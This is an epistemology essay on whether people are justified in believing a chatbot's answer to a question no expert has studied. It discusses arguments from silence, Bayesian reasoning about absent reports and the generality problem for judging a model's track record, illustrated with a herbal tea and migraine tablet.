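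### A fluent answer that nobody has checked

Suppose a chatbot replies clearly and politely that the tea and the tablet are safe together. The person doesn't know that no researcher has studied the combination. The table shows what each view would most likely imply about whether the person is justified in believing the reply.

| View | May the person believe the answer? | What would matter most |
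|---|---|---|
| Hume | Only as far as the record for similar answers supports | Whether anyone has checked answers of this kind |
| Elizabeth Fricker | No, unless they know the model is competent on this subject | The best explanation of why the model gave this answer |
| Burge, if his principle extends to machines | Yes, until they have a reason for doubt | Learning that nobody has studied the combination |
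| Moran and Hinchman | Not on the strength of assurance | Somebody who takes responsibility for the answer |
| Lackey | Only if such statements are reliable and they have some reason to trust them | Accuracy, whether or not the model believes anything |
| Craig | Not because it sounds fluent | A visible sign that separates good answers from guesses |
| Lange | No, they should withhold trust | Whether anyone has validated the model on such questions |

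Burge's principle most readily grants the person a right to believe the chatbot, and so protects them least from false answers. They don't know the one fact that would defeat that right, and the chatbot's answer doesn't reveal it. A defender of Burge could say that users should know by now that chatbots sometimes make things up. That general warning is an undercutting defeater, but if it cancels the right to believe this answer, it also seems to cancel the right to believe a correct answer about the boiling point of water. For the warning to cancel only the first right, the person needs to know how the two questions differ, and requiring that brings the view close to Fricker's.

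Fricker's approach seems to fit this case best. It requires an explanation of the answer, and we have a fairly good one. A model that has read many reassuring articles about other teas would probably reassure people about this one even if it were dangerous. If so, the model fails her test of competence. Her approach's weakness is that it relies on what ordinary people know about each other. They have had a lifetime to learn when a neighbour doesn't know what she is talking about, but few know enough about language models to come up with this explanation.

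The missing research also matters if testimony can only pass on knowledge that someone already has, as some views hold. When a chatbot correctly gives the date of a battle, a historian knew it first, and the model may carry that knowledge to the reader much as Stella does. In the tea and tablet cases, no one has such knowledge to pass on, so on these views the reader can't gain knowledge from the answer by testimony, even if it is true. Lackey's view allows for that possibility. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* examines more generally whether AI can give users knowledge that it doesn't have itself.

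A model could also work out something that nobody has published. If it sets out its reasoning and the person asking can check each step, as with a mathematical proof, they don't have to take its word. Most people who ask about a tablet can't check every step, so they still rely on the model's testimony for the rest.

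## What should a listener infer from the silence of experts?

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer can still wonder why no expert has given it. If a neighbour told you that the Eiffel Tower had collapsed last week, you could reject the story without calling anyone in Paris, because you would have heard about it already. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). It works for the Eiffel Tower because reporters watch it, but it fails when experts are silent because they never looked into the question.

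### When would you have heard?

Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, lists five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for knowledge of this kind:

1. Some group in the listener's community tends to report on such matters.
2. The group reliably uncovers the truth about them and publishes it.
3. The group has had enough time to do so.
4. The listener hasn't come across a report.
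5. The listener would have come across a report if the group had published one.

People often overestimate how much their news sources cover. In an article for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. The fall was real, but it had attracted little news coverage.

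Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends the idea to experts. Someone who can't judge the argument in a video attacking climate science can still reason that climate scientists would have dealt with a good objection, and that a major change in the scientists' views would have made the news. Levy admits that this reasoning doesn't work for fine details or obscure topics. If a video claims that a volcano on Santorini erupted around 2500 BCE, about 900 years earlier than experts had thought, the experts may have changed their minds without any newspaper reporting it.

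Levy concludes that coverage protects people's beliefs "when and where it really matters", meaning the broad scientific claims behind public policy and people's own decisions. That seems too optimistic about decisions. Someone about to drink a herbal tea needs to know whether it is safe with their migraine tablet, and no newspaper would cover that question.

### How much does silence count?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let d be the chance that you would have seen a report if the claim were true, and f the chance that you would have seen one even if it were false. Hearing nothing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

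(1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose someone claims that a popular painkiller makes one user in ten deaf. Before considering the silence, you give the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Millions of people take the painkiller, so if the claim were true, you would almost certainly have heard about it (d = 99%). False alarms are rare but possible (f = 1%). In December 2012, for example, *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush while he was still alive (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013, *The epistemology of absence-based inference*). The silence multiplies the odds by about 1/99, so the chance that the claim is true falls from 10% to about 0.1%.

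Now suppose the claim is that the tea is dangerous with the tablet, again with a 10% chance of being true. If nobody has checked, you would have heard nothing either way, so d and f are both zero and the chance stays at 10%.

Most cases fall in between, and small doubts add up. Suppose there is a 90% chance that experts work on the subject, a 90% chance that they would then have found a real danger, a 90% chance that they would have published it by now, and a 90% chance that you would have seen it. The chance that you would have heard of a real danger is then 0.9 to the power of 4, or about 66%. If experts never raise false alarms, their silence lowers a 10% chance of danger only to about 4%.

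### What historians and archaeologists do with silence

Historians call it an argument from silence when someone concludes that something did not happen because no surviving document mentions it. Langlois and Seignobos, in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), warn that most events were never written down and that most documents have since been lost. They blame the argument for the myth of the "good old times". Careless historians find no complaints from peasants in the archives and conclude that the peasants were content, when officials had kept the complaints from being published.

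But Langlois and Seignobos accept the argument from silence when an author set out to record every fact of some kind and must have known them all. Tacitus tried to list the peoples of Germany, so a people missing from his list probably didn't exist at the time. The same reasoning applies to references invented by chatbots. A journal issue's table of contents should list every article in the issue, so if a chatbot cites one that isn't there, the reference is almost certainly wrong.

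Wallach (2019) writes in *Inference from absence* that archaeologists rely on silence more than most scientists. In the early 1930s, Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, the supposed site of a city that Joshua destroys in the Bible. She reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the battle never happened. A larger dig thirty years later supported her findings.

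Wallach explains with simple numbers why a dig can justify such a conclusion. People who live in a place for a generation leave plenty of broken pots, so assume that traces exist if anyone lived there. Also assume a 10% chance of stray traces if nobody did. If a dig has an 80% chance of finding any traces that exist, finding none favours "nobody lived here" by a factor of about 5:

(1 − 0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4.6

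If archaeologists only walk over the surface, with a 20% chance of finding traces, the factor is about 1.2. Typing the names of the tea and the tablet into a search engine is more like the surface walk, while a specialist's search of the medical databases is more like the dig, though even the specialist can find only what somebody has published.

### Is it a fallacy?

Logic textbooks traditionally list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Its crudest form is "nobody has disproved it, so it must be true". Wallach quotes Copi's 1953 textbook, which allows one exception, the court of law, where the defendant is innocent until proven guilty.

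Douglas Walton argued that such arguments can be reasonable if a search has gone far enough to close the question. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that someone is a spy, that is a good reason to think they aren't one. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, a paper in *Topoi*, treats Goldberg's account as a special case of Walton's and stresses that Walton's version depends on norms for ending an argument. Those norms can settle what to do without settling what is true. For example, a court can acquit a defendant who may well be guilty, and a patient can sensibly skip the tea without believing that it is dangerous.

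Oaksford and Hahn restated Walton's theory in terms of probability, using drug safety as an example. Oaksford and Bayindir report experimental evidence for this approach.

Critics object that the probabilities are often guesswork. Wallach discusses Strevens' point that scientists can disagree about how likely a fossil was to form and survive, so they will also disagree about what its absence means. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* reports that John Lange (not the Lange who writes about deferring to AI) thought historians must judge each argument from silence separately and that none is conclusive. Both points are fair, but the uncertainty is worse in some cases than in others. Even if d for the painkiller were only 90%, the chance of deafness would still fall to about 1%.

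A listener can also be badly wrong about coverage without noticing. Levy concedes that dismissing a bad objection to good science may feel exactly the same as dismissing a good objection to bad science. In Goldberg's example, a devoted viewer of Fox News rejects reliable reports about climate change because Fox hasn't carried them. Chatbots could make this mistake easier, because a person used to getting an answer to everything may forget that some subjects have no experts reporting on them.

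### Other reasons for silence

Sociologists such as Scott Frickel and David Hess use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners or affected communities think is worth doing but nobody funds or finishes. People who live beside a chemical plant may want to know what is in their air, but nobody pays to measure it. Governments and companies decide what to fund, so these gaps aren't random. No company can patent an ordinary herbal tea, for example, so few have a reason to pay for a trial. If one tea has no trial, other teas probably don't either, so a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that they are safe.

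However, experts may also skip a study because they see no reason to expect a problem. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) use probability theory to show that the lack of an argument for a claim can, under certain conditions, be a good argument against it. One of their examples is that there is no good reason to believe leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous. Pharmacists' silence about combining the tea and the tablet is mild evidence of safety if they know how the body breaks down both and none of them has seen cause for concern, but it isn't evidence if they have never considered the two together.

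Silence can even count in favour of a claim. Madsen and Yousefi suggest that a source often stays silent because its motives conflict. A company that knows of a danger may want to warn patients but fear lawsuits, so reporters may reasonably become more suspicious when a company refuses to comment on a possible danger. A taboo can have a similar effect. If researchers can safely publish only one of two answers, and years pass without anyone publishing it, the taboo answer becomes somewhat more likely.

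The table shows how much the cause matters, using invented numbers and a 10% chance of danger at the start.

| Reason for the silence | Chance of silence if dangerous | Chance of silence if safe | New chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors have watched closely and seen nothing | 1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Somebody may have run a study | 55% | 100% | 6% |
| Nobody has looked | 100% | 100% | 10% |
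| The maker refuses to comment | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The second row assumes a 50% chance that somebody ran a study, a 90% chance that they would have found and published any danger, and no chance that they would have published a reassuring result. If researchers published reassuring results just as readily, silence would be equally likely whether or not there was a danger. It would suggest only that nobody had run a study, and the chance of danger would stay at 10%.

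### Which track record applies?

If the experts' silence doesn't help, a listener might rely on the chatbot's record. Suppose the chatbot has been right on 95% of the questions that people could check, and that these make up 90% of what people ask. Its accuracy on the other 10% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%.

Statisticians call the choice of record the reference-class problem. In epistemology, a version of it threatens process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998) describe light reaching a person's eyes and setting off events in the brain that end in a belief. That exact sequence happens only once, so it makes no sense to ask how often it produces true beliefs. Only a type of process can be reliable, and every sequence belongs to many types. They call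 the difficulty of choosing among these types the generality problem.

*The generality problem for reliabilism*, listed on PhilPapers and PhilArchive, gives the example of a belief that you are looking at a computer. The process that formed the belief could be described as visual perception, visual perception in good conditions, or visual perception in good conditions at this exact place and time. In this example, the belief would be moderately justified on the first description, highly justified on the second, and impeccably justified on the third if that description covers just one true belief.

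A chatbot's answer about the tea and the tablet likewise belongs to several groups: all its answers, its answers about medicines, and its answers to questions that nobody has studied. The first group might be 95% right and the second 90%, but nobody knows the figure for the third. If we narrow the group to this one answer, its accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and we can't tell which without knowing the correct answer.

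Philosophers have offered several replies, and none has won general agreement:

- Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that the dispute partly concerns how often people agree in their judgements of reliability, which is a question for experiments. Olsson thinks that work in cognitive psychology supports optimism. But people could all agree to judge the chatbot by its answers about medicines and still be using a poor guide to this one.
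- James Beebe proposed using the broadest group that no further relevant detail would split into more and less reliable parts. This is attractive for chatbots, because it requires separating silent questions from documented ones if accuracy differs between them. Julien Dutant and Olsson later argued that the rule either gives no definite result or keeps splitting until every true belief counts as reliable and every false one as unreliable.
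- Michael Bishop argued that every theory of justification faces the problem, so it can't count against reliabilism in particular. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes this.

A person deciding whether to believe a chatbot doesn't need a general solution. They need to know whether a particular difference between questions is likely to affect accuracy, and here there is a good reason to think so. Much of the chatbot's success on documented questions comes from having read the answer or found it online, which it can't have done for the tea and the tablet. So the 95% is the wrong figure to use, even if nobody can supply the right one. (Calibrating a model on separate groups of questions runs into the same lack of data.)

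### Keeping score without an answer key

Nobody can build a track record directly on questions that experts leave unanswered, because there are no answers to check against, and a question leaves this group once someone answers it. There are four main substitutes for a direct track record.

Researchers can check a model's answers to open questions by storing them until someone settles the questions. Suppose they store 100 answers, and after five years studies have settled 20 of the questions, of which the model got 16 right. That is 80%, but its total across all 100 could be anywhere from 16 to 96. The settled questions may not resemble the rest, since scientists tend to study what is cheap to test, important or already suspicious. People will probably also be using a different model by then.

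Nobody knows the answers when forecasts are made, so a forecaster can't simply have read them. A well-calibrated record therefore shows some ability to judge the unknown. But forecasting contests use questions that will have a clear answer by a certain date. A good record on elections and share prices shows little about how well a forecaster can judge whether a tea affects a medicine, and most questions of that kind have no date by which they will be answered.

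Researchers could find 40 herb-medicine pairs that scientists first tested after a model's training ended, then ask the model about them with web search turned off. This test comes closest to the question about the tea. Suppose the model gets 28 right, or 70%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. And if 28 of the 40 pairs were safe, a program that always answered "safe" would score just as well. Researchers should therefore also report how many of the 12 dangerous pairs the model recognised.

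Anyone running this test must choose what counts as similar, so the generality problem comes up again. Scientists often test a pair because they already suspect an interaction, and the training text may include articles about that suspicion. The model has no such hint about a pair that nobody has worried about.

If a computer can check a model's proof, people don't need the model's track record, because the check is evidence about that particular answer. They still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, since a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. This method works for mathematics but not for the earlier example of the tea and the tablet.

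The test on similar pairs is the most useful of the four for the tea and the tablet, because it would at least reveal a model that reassures people about everything. Questions that are later resolved provide a good check on that test, if researchers store the model's answers before the results come out.

### What to do with a particular answer

Expert silence counts heavily against a chatbot's answer when experts would have reported it if it were true. If a chatbot says that the regulator banned a popular tablet last month, and the regulator's website doesn't mention a ban, the answer is almost certainly wrong. The same goes for some claims about research. If a chatbot says that three large trials found a tea safe to drink with the tablet, and a thorough search finds no trials, the claim about the trials is almost certainly false, but whether the tea is safe remains an open question.

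If nobody has studied the question, the experts' silence isn't evidence for or against the chatbot's answer. It still removes a reason to trust the chatbot, which can't have learned the answer from a study. Suppose 90% of such pairs are safe, and the chatbot answers "safe" for 95% of the safe pairs and 90% of the dangerous ones. Its answer then raises the chance that a pair is safe only from 90% to 90.5%. The person would probably have been fine anyway, and the chatbot's confident answer is almost no evidence that their pair isn't one of the dangerous ones.

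An independent check can outweigh experts' silence even when that silence is strong evidence. Suppose a chatbot offers a one-page proof of a theorem that hundreds of mathematicians have tried and failed to prove. They would probably have found a proof that short, so their failure might lower the chance that this one is correct from 50% to about 5%. If a proof checker that accepts only 1 in 1,000 faulty proofs then accepts this one, the chance rises to about 98%.

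A pharmacist can't offer that kind of certainty about the tea, but she can look up which enzymes break down its main ingredients and whether the tablet relies on the same ones. If it does, she has a reason for caution even if no warnings have been published. Otherwise, she can say that the combination is probably safe but that nobody has tested it.
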